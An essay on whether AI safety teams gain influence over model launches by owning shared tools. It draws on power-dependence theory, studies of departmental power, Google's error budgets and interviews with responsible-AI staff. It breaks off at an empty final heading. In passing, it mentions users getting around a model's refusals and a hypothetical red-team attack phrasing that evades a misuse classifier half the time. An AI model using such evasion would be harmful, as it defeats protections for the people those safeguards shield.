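# Shared safety tools as a source of influence over AI launches

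## What safety teams own, and when dependence on a tool becomes power

A safety team at an artificial intelligence (AI) company works to find and reduce harm from the company's AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have such teams, under various names. Product teams build products and models and release them on a schedule. The two kinds of team meet most often in the weeks before a release, when the product team wants to ship and the safety team may have found a reason to wait.

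Many safety teams build and run tools as well as giving opinions. They run the systems that test a model, train the filters that catch misuse, and maintain the software that records what a model may do. Safety infrastructure means the tools and services that a safety team runs and that other teams need to train, test or release a model.

If a product team cannot ship without something the safety team owns, the safety team seems to have power over the launch date. But owning a necessary tool could also give the safety team a delivery date, like any other supplier, and leave it working towards the launch. Sociologists debated a similar question in the 1960s and 1970s, using factories and breweries as examples, and much of what they found applies here.

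### From training to release

Companies differ in the details, but they usually develop and release a model in roughly the following way. Engineers first train a large model on large amounts of text, code and images. The model can then continue a passage of text but does not yet follow instructions reliably, so they train it further (post-training) to answer questions, use tools and refuse some requests. Staff save versions of the model along the way and test them. Some weeks before the planned launch, they choose a release candidate, the version they intend to release, and test it much more thoroughly. Someone senior then decides whether to release it. The company often gives the model to a small group of customers before everyone else, and staff continue to watch for misuse after the launch.

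Policy tooling is used earliest. It consists of the written rules for what a model or product may do, and the software that applies and records them. For example, somebody has to write down what the model should do when a user asks how much of a painkiller would be fatal. The people who train the model need that text before they can make training examples, and whoever signs off the release needs it to judge whether the model behaves as intended. Without policy tooling, a product team would have to settle hundreds of such questions alone, and would have no record of who agreed to which exception.

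An evaluation platform is the shared system that tests a model and reports the scores people use in release decisions. It sends a saved version of the model thousands of test questions, grades the answers (with a script, a second model or a human marker) and stores the scores beside those of earlier models. A product team without one could still write its own tests, but it would struggle to tell whether the new candidate behaves worse than the model already on sale, because nobody would have tested both in the same way. Several companies have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such rules, staff need the test results to know which safeguards a model requires.

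A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its failures before others do. The staff who run a red-teaming programme recruit the attackers, some from outside the company, give them early access to the release candidate and collect the attacks that worked. Most of this has to happen late, since an attack on an early version may fail on the final one. A product team that skips red-teaming saves some weeks but learns about the same failures from customers or journalists.

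A misuse classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful use. It runs on every request for as long as the product is on sale, so engineers have to build it into the system that serves the model. It adds some cost and delay to each answer, and each false positive (a harmless request wrongly flagged) annoys a customer. Without a classifier, the product team has only the model's own trained refusals, which determined users often find ways around.

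### Advice, tools and the right to stop

The claim that a safety team delayed a launch can cover quite different events. Outsiders tend to make this claim when a launch slips after the team has objected.

The safety team may only have advised delaying the release, and the person who decides agreed. Next time that person may disagree, and the team will have no recourse.

The safety team may instead have owned a tool that the product team needed. Owning the tool gives the safety team no right to decide anything, but until it delivers, the product team cannot go ahead, or can do so only with some drawback.

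Stop authority is the recognised right to delay or cancel a release, not just advise against it. A company creates it through a rule or a senior person's decision, and a team can have it without owning any tools. Google's reliability engineers have something close to it through error budgets, which let them hold back new releases of a service that has failed too often.

Owning a tool, giving advice and having the authority to stop a launch are easy to confuse at a launch gate, a step that a release must pass before it can go ahead. A safety team may run the test at the gate while a vice-president decides what a bad score means. The safety team then owns a tool and gives advice, but the vice-president has the stop authority. At the gate, some companies ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Here too, who can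 reject the document matters more than who writes it.

### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) gives a short account of how dependence becomes power. Richard Emerson, a sociologist at the University of Cincinnati, objected to ranking people or groups as more or less powerful in general. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom.

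He then defined dependence. Party B depends on party A more, the more B has invested in goals that A can help or hinder, and less, the more easily B can reach those goals somewhere else. The cost of going elsewhere counts too, so an alternative that exists but is very expensive does little to free B. Emerson's example was a home builder and a loan agency. The builder's dependence grows with the wish for the house and shrinks if other lenders have money to offer. Power he defined as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. He joined the two definitions in a pair of equations:

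P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Under these equations, a safety team's power over a product team equals the product team's dependence on the safety team, and the same holds in reverse.

The word "potentially" matters because Emerson held that power can be seen only when A makes a demand that B does not want to meet. If a safety team always hands over its classifier on time and never asks for anything awkward in return, nobody, including the team, knows how much power it has. Emerson also did not limit power to one subject. A product team that badly needs a classifier might give way on something unrelated, such as a minimum age for users, and this is probably what people mean when they call a tool leverage.

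When one side depends more than the other, Emerson called the difference a power advantage, and he thought such relations unstable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for relief. He listed four ways in which the balance can return, which he called balancing operations. All of them have plain equivalents in a software company:

- The weaker side loses interest in the goal. The product team drops the feature that needed the classifier.
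- The weaker side finds another source. The product team trains a filter of its own or buys one.
- The stronger side comes to care more about what the weaker side can give, usually because the weaker side offers it status. The product team gives the safety team a seat in launch meetings, public credit and perhaps more staff.
- The stronger side loses its alternatives, as when workers form a union. Several product teams go to the chief executive together.

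A safety team that has just discovered how much others need its tool should expect some of this to follow.

Emerson's account also covers stop authority, which he would have called plain authority. He described it as power that the rest of the group backs, within limits the group sets. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors support the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, they would take the professor's side. Emerson added that somebody with authority is obliged to use it. A team with stop authority therefore has to stop launches that meet the agreed conditions, and cannot properly stop others, whereas a team with a scarce tool can bargain with it.

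### From small groups to departments

Emerson reasoned mostly from pairs and small groups. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, studied departments and traced the power of each to the division of labour inside the organisation. In a 1989 memoir, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson wrote that a department's power comes from a combination of its ability to cope with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace (non-substitutability) and how central it is to the work of others. Together these give it control over "contingencies", which are needs of one department that the activities of another affect. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* quotes the 1971 paper's example of an engineering department that gains power by quickly repairing breakdowns that would otherwise interrupt several lines of work.

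Hickson's three conditions sort the four safety tools in a way that Emerson's two variables alone do not. The sorting below is rough and may not fit a particular company.

| Tool | Uncertainty that it settles | What a product team could use instead | What stops if the tool stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation platform | Whether the candidate is worse, or more dangerous, than the last model | Its own tests, public benchmarks, an outside testing firm | The release decision loses its scores; customers notice nothing |
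| Misuse classifier | How much harmful use will get through | An older classifier, a bought filter, a more cautious model | Possibly every request, within seconds |
| Red-teaming programme | Which attacks work | Contractors, or payments to outsiders who report flaws | Very little, for weeks |
| Policy tooling | What the model should do in disputed cases | Rules copied from the last product, advice from lawyers | New training examples and sign-offs, slowly |

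No tool scores high in every column. The classifier is central to the product once engineers have built it in, but a company that has released models before will usually have an older one to fall back on. An evaluation platform answers the question executives care about most, but its absence does not stop a release unless someone has decided that the release needs its scores.

### The mechanics in the tobacco factories

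Hickson got the idea that power gathers around uncertainty from Michel Crozier, a French sociologist. Hickson recalled that a textbook footnote announcing Crozier's forthcoming book, *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, had settled what his team would study. Half of the book's evidence came from the French state tobacco monopoly, which Crozier called the Industrial Monopoly.

Rules governed nearly everything in its factories, and everybody could predict what the next day would bring. Crozier's chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* describes how seniority decided who got which job and how staff were very rarely promoted from one category to another. Supervisors could neither reward nor punish workers, so they had little power over them, and workers had little to bargain with.

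Machine breakdowns were the exception, because no rule could fix in advance when a machine would stop or for how long. A stoppage disrupted the operators' work, made them hurry afterwards to catch up and, if it lasted, could move them to another post. Only the maintenance mechanics could repair the machine, and the shop-floor supervisors didn't know enough to check their work or dispute how long a repair should take. The mechanics took care to keep it that way. They explained nothing and treated it as a serious offence for an operator to tinker with her own machine. The written maintenance instructions and drawings disappeared from the factories, so the knowledge passed only from one mechanic to another. Workers who ranked well below management thus held a good deal of power over the daily life of the shop. Crozier counted this "parallel" power, which grows around whatever the rules leave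 uncertain, among the basic elements of a bureaucracy.

The story is the best evidence that a necessary service gives its owners power, but the mechanics' position depended on secrecy. A safety team that copied them would have to leave its tests undocumented and its classifier impossible for anyone else to run. Good practice in safety work is to publish methods and build tools that other teams can run themselves, which makes the owner easier to replace. The mechanics' power was also limited. They gained deference and freedom from supervision, but no say in what the factory made or when a new cigarette went on sale.

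### What tests of the theory found

Hickson's team tested their theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, chosen because each had the same few departments. Lucas (1983) summarizes the result, which drew on four departments in each of seven firms, in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*. Coping with uncertainty mattered most to a department's power, followed by immediacy (how quickly others suffer if the department stops), difficulty of replacement, and the number of other departments it was connected to. Coping with uncertainty was not sufficient alone, and powerful departments tended to do fairly well on several conditions.

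Henry Lucas, of New York University, then tested the theory on information services, the department that ran the company's computers for the other departments and the one that most resembles an AI safety team with shared tools. He expected it to rank high because it had taken over tasks that other departments used to do by hand, it was hard to replace, and its systems reached into many parts of the firm. His researchers visited 40 factories of three large companies and had the heads of accounting, engineering, marketing, production and information services rate one another's departments on scales from 1 to 7.

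Information services came last of the five departments, averaging 2.97 for influence and 3.43 for power, compared with 4.97 and 5.70 for production. The influence scale covered decisions on prices, budgets, equipment and the introduction of new products, so it comes close to measuring influence over launches. The results still supported the theory, since managers who rated a department as better at coping with uncertainty, harder to replace or more necessary to their own work also tended to rate it as more powerful. Lucas had been wrong about information services. Other managers thought it did routine work by set procedures and was the second easiest of the five to replace.

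His averages also show that a department can be needed without being powerful. Managers reported depending on accounting more than on engineering or marketing, yet they rated it below both in power and influence. They thought accounting was the easiest department to replace.

Lucas offered several explanations for his result. The theory may have left out the power a department gains from being close to the firm's purpose, which in a factory is production. Senior managers may also not have regarded computing as essential, and so left the department out of their planning, partly because it had performed poorly in the past. Both explanations would make the computer department's weakness real. But Lucas also suspected that the ratings understated its power, because managers did not realise how many of their daily operations ran on its systems and noticed them only when something went wrong. Emerson's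 notion of potential power would allow for a department that is stronger than anyone thinks, but that power will not help it win an argument about a launch date if nobody has noticed it.

Later studies mostly agree with Lucas. Other researchers' re-examination of his work, also titled *Organizational power and the information services department*, used basically the same procedures and produced similar results. In *Plant Management, the Locus of Decision Making, and the Information Services Department*, Lucas and Palley (1986) asked 37 plant managers instead of department heads. The plant managers also ranked information services last of five for its importance to success, although its power was greater where decisions were more centralised. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, studied 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for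 a modified version of the theory. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* found that the powerful executives were those who coped with the main demand their industry's environment made on the firm. For an AI company, that demand may be speed in one year and a regulator's questions in the next, so the balance of power between product and safety teams ought to shift with it.

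Lucas collected his data at a single point in time, so he could not establish that the conditions caused the power. He also measured what managers thought of each other, which may not match who wins an actual dispute. None of these studies looked at AI companies.

### What the tool's owner needs from everyone else

Under Emerson's second equation, the product team has power over the safety team to the extent that the safety team depends on it. A safety team that runs tools needs a budget and computing power, often from the same pool of chips that the product team wants for training and for serving customers. It needs early access to the release candidate so that it has something to test. Above all, it needs users. A misuse classifier that no product runs protects nobody, and its owners will struggle to defend their budget at the next review. The product team can supply or withhold most of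 these things. A safety team that only writes reports needs much less from the product team.

Delays also weaken the owner's position. Lucas described a budget manager whose department had always prepared its statements by hand. If the work fell behind, the manager could arrange overtime or hire temporary help. Once a computer system did the job, the manager could only wait and hope that information services would finish on schedule. Only the system's owner could resolve this new uncertainty, which on Hickson's theory should have made the owner powerful. Perhaps it did a little, but it also made the owner the one to blame for delays. Lucas thought information services' reputation for slowness was one reason for its low standing, and he saw the growing interest in minicomputers and personal computers as an attempt by users to regain local control. *The paradox of information systems* links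 this to credibility, since colleagues are unlikely to see a function as able to bring about major change if they do not trust it.

Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for what happens when people change their own values so that meeting a stronger party's demands hurts less. A safety team that sits in every launch meeting, shares the deadline and receives praise when the product ships may come to think of the launch date as its own and stop wanting to object, so nobody has to overrule it.

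Emerson insisted that two parties who need each other equally can still have strong power over each other. A safety team with no tools has no power of this kind. Whether a tool helps its owner delay a launch then depends on which side could more easily end the relationship, and on whether the safety team would ever risk it by asking for a delay.

### A classifier that is two weeks late

Whether a safety team gains power from a tool others rely on depends on the circumstances. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety team promised a new misuse classifier by that date, but finds in May that it won't be ready until 15 June. The product team measures all harms in days of delay. If launching without the new classifier would do as much damage as s days of delay, the product team will wait up to s days.

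*The product team has a substitute.* Last year's classifier still works, but it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, compared with 0.2% for the new one. At ten million requests a day, using the old classifier means 80,000 more annoyed customers daily, or about 1.1 million over the fortnight until the new one is ready. The product team judges this to be as bad as five days of delay. Waiting would take fourteen days, so the team launches on 1 June with the old classifier and switches later. If the new one had been four days late, the team would have waited. The safety team can therefore delay the launch by up to five days, and each improvement to the old classifier lowers that limit.

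*The product team has no substitute.* The model can do things that no earlier one could, and the old classifier was not built to catch them. Launching without a classifier would be as bad as a thirty-day delay. The official launch date moves to 15 June, but the head of product asks for news every morning, lends the safety team four engineers and suggests that the classifier could cover four kinds of harm at first instead of six. The model launches on 10 June with a classifier that covers four. Waiting for the tool has delayed the launch by nine days, but nobody on the safety team wanted the delay, and the pressure it created led them to drop two of the six categories. In Emerson's terms, the safety team has made no demand and overcome no resistance. A late delivery of chips would have had the same effect. In July the product team starts to hire its own classifier engineers.

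*The company has a rule that no model of this kind may launch until its classifier passes a set test.* How long the launch waits without the classifier now depends on how hard it is to get round the rule. If the chief executive grants exceptions to anyone who asks, the delay may be a day or two, shorter than the delay caused by the tool's scarcity alone. If nobody can grant one, the launch waits until the classifier passes. People will then argue about how many harmful requests the classifier may miss, who chose that number and whether this model really is "of this kind". This fits a view that an essay in La Vie des idées attributes to Crozier, that the people inside any formal organisation will always rework it to their advantage.

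Suppose instead that the classifier is ready on time, but on 30 May the red team finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past it half the time. Without a rule, the safety team's warning is only advice, even if no substitute exists, because the product team already has the finished tool. The safety team could refuse to switch the classifier on, but it would probably lose trust and funding. Under the rule, the launch waits because the classifier has failed its test, provided the test covers new attacks, and the safety team doesn't have to withhold anything. A lack of substitutes can delay a launch when the safety team is late, but it gives the team much less influence if it delivers on time and then finds a problem.

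### Five questions for any launch

News of a delay, or of a launch that went ahead on time, seldom reveals which of these situations lay behind it. To find out, one has to ask:

1. Who owned the tool? A safety team may have built it while a product team or an outside firm controls it by the time of the launch.
2. Could the product team do without it? An older version or a bought replacement counts, and so does simply launching with nothing.
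3. What happened to the release date? It may have moved or held, and a date that held may hide a smaller product or a weaker safeguard.
4. Who took the decision? The person who announced a delay is often not the person who could have refused one.
5. What did the safety team take on or give up? It may have gained staff or a formal right to be heard, and it may have accepted a deadline, a lower standard or the blame.

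## Google's error budgets: a reliability team that can stop releases

The first case comes from web services, where the harm is a product that stops working. Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) run services such as Search and Gmail alongside the developers who write them. The SREs own much of the monitoring and automation and take turns being on call, which for services like these means responding to a fault within about five minutes at any hour.

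In the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on reliability, Ben Treynor Sloss, who joined the company in 2003 and founded its reliability team, describes the problem the team was meant to solve. Roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, so the people who respond to outages want few changes, while developers want to release features as soon as they can. Traditional operations teams respond with launch gates, often a checklist with an item for every past cause of an outage. Developers soon learn to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" (switching on code that is already in place), or they split up the product so that less of it is reviewed.

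Google's alternative lets SREs halt the releases of a service once it has failed too often, and leaves developers free to release until then.

### How a budget runs out

The two teams first agree on what to measure, usually the share of events that are good. For a website, this might be the share of requests it answers successfully. They then agree on a service-level objective (SLO), a target for that share over a fixed period. The error budget is one minus the objective. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its 2018 workbook, gives the example of a service with an objective of 99.9% and 3 million requests in four weeks. Its budget is 0.1% of 3 million, or 3,000 failed requests, and an outage that causes 1,500 failures uses up half of it.

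The objective is set below 100%, though Treynor Sloss makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't notice the last fraction of a percent of a service's reliability, and a service that is never allowed to fail can't be changed. Google's *Embracing Risk*, also from the 2016 book, describes a scheme in which product managers set the objective and a neutral monitoring system measures the result. Developers may release as long as some of the error budget is left.

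Suppose the service in the example normally fails 50 requests a day, or 1,400 in four weeks. A bad release causes 1,500 more failures, bringing the total to 2,900, and releases continue. Ten days later another bad release causes 400 more, bringing the total to 3,300, and releases stop. Google recommends a rolling window, in which failures drop out of the count after four weeks. Unless the everyday failure rate changes, the freeze lasts 18 days, until the first bad release leaves the window. If the developers spend the freeze fixing bugs and halve the everyday failures, the total falls by 25 a day and they can release again after 12 days.

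Steven Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), written for an imaginary mobile game, halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs when the service exceeds its error budget. The developers must work on reliability if their own code or procedures caused the problem. They may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault or a service whose owners have frozen releases. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one urgent repair.

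Thurgood calls halting change undesirable, and Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a drastic last resort. Much of the budget's effect should come before a freeze. Google says that when the budget is nearly gone, developers themselves ask for more testing or slower releases because they don't want to lose the next launch. The company adds that this depends on SREs having the authority to stop launches.

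### When a product team objects

Under Thurgood's policy, the SRE team can apply the rule, but disputes about the calculation or what the policy requires go to the chief technology officer. Treynor Sloss acknowledges that developers might not accept a freeze for the rest of a quarter unless their own management orders it.

A product team that refuses a freeze also has a legitimate way to end it. If the budget is spent and not everyone thinks the freeze is appropriate, Google advises the parties to return to the stage of approving the policy, where they may loosen the objective. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the budget in the example to 6,000 failures and end the freeze the same day. This can be the right decision, since users may be happy with the service as it is. But it also lets a determined product manager get the release out by persuading the others to accept a worse target.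 Even then, the SREs gain something, because somebody has to propose the lower target openly and under their own name.

Some other companies calculate error budgets but don't enforce them. Google calls this "an SLO without teeth", and the *SLO and Error Budget Execution Manual* (2026), a guide on the personal blog youngju.dev, describes it as the usual way that adoption fails. A team puts a 99.9% target on a dashboard, but the target never affects a release.

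A forum post on tianpan.co has a more detailed account of failure, though it is one person's story and hard to check. The writer's company configured its software to block releases automatically when the error budget ran out. After one day, engineering leaders demanded a way to override the block, and within a week every release had an approved override. The company then gave the decision to a group from engineering, product and SRE, where product always won. Next it set aside 30% of engineering time for reliability over two weeks, but managers kept taking the time for urgent features. Only showing the state of the budget in the weekly business review helped somewhat.

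The company had a number, a measurement and a mechanical block, but none of them stopped the release once leaders wanted it. If the story is accurate, it is strong evidence against the idea that controlling the release software gives a team power over releases.

### Handing a service back

Google's SREs can also hand operational work back to a service's developers. The company caps SREs' operational work, such as answering pages and handling tickets, at 50% of their time. When a service needs more than that, managers can send the excess to the developers as bugs, tickets and pager shifts until the load falls. Google's *Being On-Call* explains that in extreme cases SREs can "give back the pager", leaving the developers to answer every alert themselves until the service meets the SRE team's standards. This is rare and usually temporary. Andrew Widdowson, a Google SRE, explains in Google's *On-Call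 Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)* that the reason for such arrangements is that developers need to "feel the pain of the service" to improve it.

When site reliability engineers (SREs) hand a service back to its developers, the developers can still release changes, but they must handle its outages themselves. The threat works because developers depend on SREs more than SREs depend on any one service. Google generally keeps the ratio of SREs to developers below 10%, and more teams ask for help than the SREs can support.

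To get that help, a service must pass a Production Readiness Review. One to three SREs study its design and past incidents and work through a checklist, which may ask whether an update reaches too much of the system at once or whether monitoring detects every failure that users see. They then negotiate a list of improvements with the developers, help make them, train the rest of the SRE team and gradually take over the service. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* estimates that this takes two or three SREs two or three quarters per service.

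In its original form, the review usually dealt with services that had already launched, so it was not generally a launch gate. A developer team that failed the review, or never asked for it, could still have a product on the market but would go without close SRE support, as many Google services do.

SREs began building shared frameworks because the reviews took so long. These frameworks are software components with approved monitoring, logging and traffic control built in. One SRE could usually take over a service that used them in one quarter. Teams that would never get their own SRE could use them too. The frameworks are the closest thing Google's SREs own to an AI safety team's shared tools. They probably improved more services than the freezes did, but they also gave SREs fewer occasions to refuse anything.

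The company can also end an SRE team's role. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes two SRE teams that supported an important data pipeline for about a decade. Three years before that support ended, the pipeline's developers began planning a replacement system. Communication between the developers and the SREs broke down, and the company disbanded both SRE teams and gave the developers control of the old and new systems. The SREs could be replaced, and the developers accepted the extra work.

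### What the SREs gave in exchange

In return for the power to freeze releases, the reliability team accepts that it cannot use the budget to block a release while some of it is left, even if an SRE thinks the release is reckless. The team also gives up the goal of zero outages and takes on day-to-day responsibility for keeping the service running. Developers get a predictable rule they can plan around.

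The error budget works largely because product managers accept the figure before anyone knows which launch it will delay. That makes it hard for them to call it an excuse later, particularly if the count comes from monitoring that neither team can adjust. But the forum account suggests that even a fair figure isn't enough unless executives leave it alone. Being able to hand a service back also helps, because it gives SREs an option short of a freeze when developers neglect the service.

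Most of the evidence for this comes from Google's own engineers, who were writing partly to recommend the method. They say much more about how the rule should work than about how often a freeze held when a product team badly wanted to ship.

### Would it work for misuse?

Several parts of the scheme would work for a misuse classifier or an evaluation suite with little change. A company can write down the pass mark before the release candidate exists, name the person who settles disputes and list the exceptions. It can also test its policy on invented scenarios to find the awkward cases, as Google engineers Tipton and Bramley (2018) did with a policy for missed objectives in *Applying the Escalation Policy*.

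A safety classifier's failures are much harder to count than a web server's. When a web server fails, it returns an error code that software can count. When a harmful request gets past a classifier, the system records a normal, successful answer. Suppose a product receives ten million requests a day, one in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of those. Five harmful requests get through each day. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen requests a day would find one of them about every 200 days, which is too rare to track a four-week budget. They would find more by reading requests the classifier scored as borderline, but they would still miss the harmful ones it passed with high confidence.

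A classifier's false positives are easy to count. At 10 million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.2% means 20,000 wrongly blocked requests, and reviewers can estimate that number from a small sample of blocked requests. A budget for false positives would work much like Google's, except that it would protect the product team, because the obvious response to exceeding it is to make the classifier more lenient. A safety team would benefit more from a budget for requests that go through unscreened because the classifier crashed or took too long. Those requests can also be counted, and limiting them guards against real harm, but the budget would not help with requests that the classifier screened and misjudged.

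Google has run into the same limit with its own products. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, that error budgets worked well for simple web services but that some products now have losses that must never occur, which means "error budgets of zero". With a budget of zero, the first failure is already a disaster, so the budget gives no warning. Google's SREs have therefore taken up hazard analysis, a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT to find dangerous interactions in a system before they cause an accident. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on the method, which covers outages in which no component fails.

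The older book already treated some failures as too serious to manage by counting errors. If a contacts application fails to show some profile pictures, engineers fix it in the normal way. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. Severe misuse is more like the second case.

An evaluation suite partly solves this problem by creating its own events. O'Reilly's *The Site Reliability Workbook* similarly suggests sending artificial traffic to services with too few users to measure. A safety team might run 2,000 attacks on a release candidate and agree with the product team that at most 20 may succeed. This also works before a first launch, when an error budget has nothing to count yet. But the score covers only the attacks the safety team thought of, and attackers will invent others. The measurement also isn't neutral,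 because the safety team writes the attacks and often marks the answers. A product team that fails by three attacks will want to dispute those results. An outside tester, or a test set that both teams approved, would make such disputes easier to settle.

The idea of spending an error budget fits serious AI misuse badly. Google advises teams with plenty of budget left to release features faster, but it would be strange to tell a product team that some serious misuse is acceptable because the previous month was quiet.

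Handing the tool back to developers would also be a weak threat. Developers who take back an unreliable service get woken at night when it fails, but those who take back a misuse classifier may be glad to switch it off, since misuse mostly harms strangers. A company could reduce this difference by making developers answer the abuse reports.

Google's nearest equivalent to a misuse classifier is a set of anti-abuse tools that protects most of its products. Attackers kept changing their methods, so the tools' developers needed to deploy new protections fast, but the SREs wanted deeper analysis of how each change would affect the wider system. Over several years, the anti-abuse group built its own infrastructure team, called Ares, with the SREs' help, and the SREs stopped vetting each new feature. According to Google, developers moved faster and reliability didn't suffer. A company that copied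 the release freeze for AI models would need to exempt classifier updates, as Thurgood exempts security fixes, or the freeze would delay new protections too.

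## Responsible-AI teams that supply toolkits: what interview studies found

Google's reliability engineers can freeze releases because product managers agreed to this rule in advance. Responsible-AI teams, which work on harms such as biased decisions and systems nobody can explain, have rarely had such a rule. Many have instead given product teams tools, hoping that people who use them will find problems earlier and listen more when the responsible-AI team objects.

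In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) analysed the text of 27 toolkits, chosen from 57 found in research papers and web searches. Technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had produced 16 of them. Many were software that compares how a model treats different groups of people, and others were worksheets, checklists or packs of discussion cards.

Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 400 men and 500 women would repay a loan. The model approves 400 men and 400 women, all of whom would repay. It has approved 40% of each group, so the demographic disparity (the gap between the groups' approval rates) is zero. But it has also rejected 100 women who would have repaid, so a second metric, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, gives 100% for men and 80% for women.

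Software can calculate fairness measures, but somebody has to decide which one matters and how large a gap is acceptable. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. One recalled that when he recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor the company specified one. Until a company agrees on a pass mark, staff can use a bad score to raise concerns but not to hold up a release.

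### Whether product teams use them

It is unclear from the interviews how many product teams use voluntary toolkits, but several accounts suggest that many ignore them. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each team had its own standards and launches went through review. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

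Some ethics staff responded by automating their tools and making them as easy to use as possible. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises interviews with 11 machine-learning practitioners, which showed that beginners struggled with fairness toolkits and wanted more teaching material in them. But product teams can still skip a tool that is easy to use.

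*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes a way round this. The study used interviews and workshops with 23 people at 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers, who had all worked on fairness. One data scientist had written a fairness checklist for product teams, but the company had refused several times to adopt it. A colleague then suggested adding the questions to the company's privacy assessment, a ten-question form that every product team already had to complete before a launch, and after that nobody had to persuade the teams to answer them.

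The launch now depended on the form, which belonged to the privacy team. The fairness staff gained answers and attention, but nothing in the data scientist's account suggests they could reject a bad answer. The data scientist doubted the arrangement would last and wanted a separate fairness assessment. Everyone who described borrowing a privacy process in this way worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees. Smaller companies may not have a privacy process to borrow.

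Other staff found incentives for product teams. A product manager in the same study scored models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without any fairness analysis, because engineers dislike low scores. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 people at 13 companies. Ten were scientists or engineers, and the rest were managers, executives or product staff. One interviewee offered to cut compliance paperwork for teams that could show they were dealing with responsible-AI concerns. In Emerson's terms, a product team that can ignore a toolkit without consequence doesn't depend on whoever supplies it, but it may depend on someone who can reduce its paperwork.

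### What happens close to a launch

Product teams often came to the responsible-AI team only after training a model, shortly before they meant to release it. Ali and colleagues heard that this led to scrambles to fix problems before the deadline, when they could be fixed at all. Senior management set the launch dates, and product managers controlled the staff time and money for any extra work, such as relabelling a dataset. Most managers were friendly about such requests. One former employee of a large technology company said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch.

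Anyone who wanted to do more than supply toolkits needed a senior ally. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. People who objected to a feature also had to prove their case. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for evidence that it would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, so the company carried on by default.

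Wang and colleagues did find one way to delay a release. An interviewee at a social media company described "time-boxes", in which the responsible-AI team persuades a product team to postpone deployment for a fixed number of weeks and work on the problem in that time. Product teams accept this more readily because they know when the delay will end. But the product team must agree to the delay and only has to show effort, so a time-box, unlike Google's freeze, can end with the problem unsolved. Wang and colleagues point out that effort is hard to enforce and does little for users the product still harms.

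Conditions seem to have changed slowly. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), many practitioners now have responsible AI as a formal duty, whereas earlier studies found mostly self-motivated individuals doing the work. Leaders still push back, and the pace of the work still discourages people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, also describes severe understaffing and evaluations squeezed into timetables set by product teams or model developers. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

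### How staff win priority

Responsible-AI staff have no right to stop anything, so they rely on arguments. Bad publicity was the only argument that all 16 of Wang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to show to colleagues. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations, who worked in product management, engineering, law, policy and other functions. Some would ask in a meeting what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. But fear of criticism from journalists also led one company in Wang and colleagues' study to avoid any visible measure, even though it worked on responsible AI.

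Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' participants also cited the law, particularly fines. But some rules stop companies from collecting the data on race or gender that they would need to measure unfairness.

Appeals to revenue were common but often lost to short-term targets, so some staff changed their vocabulary. A woman who had held ethics roles at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This argument works only when the fairer product is also better by the product team's own measures.

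Much also depended on personal ties. One ethics worker would find out who had the most influence in a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Others earned goodwill by answering quickly and being pleasant to work with. These ties are fragile because technology companies reorganise often. The intern at the engagement-driven company had three managers in three months.

When responsible-AI teams warn of bad publicity or legal trouble, the threat comes from journalists, courts and regulators. A team can give these warnings without owning any tool. A toolkit strengthens them mainly by producing results that would look bad if they became public.

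### What it costs them

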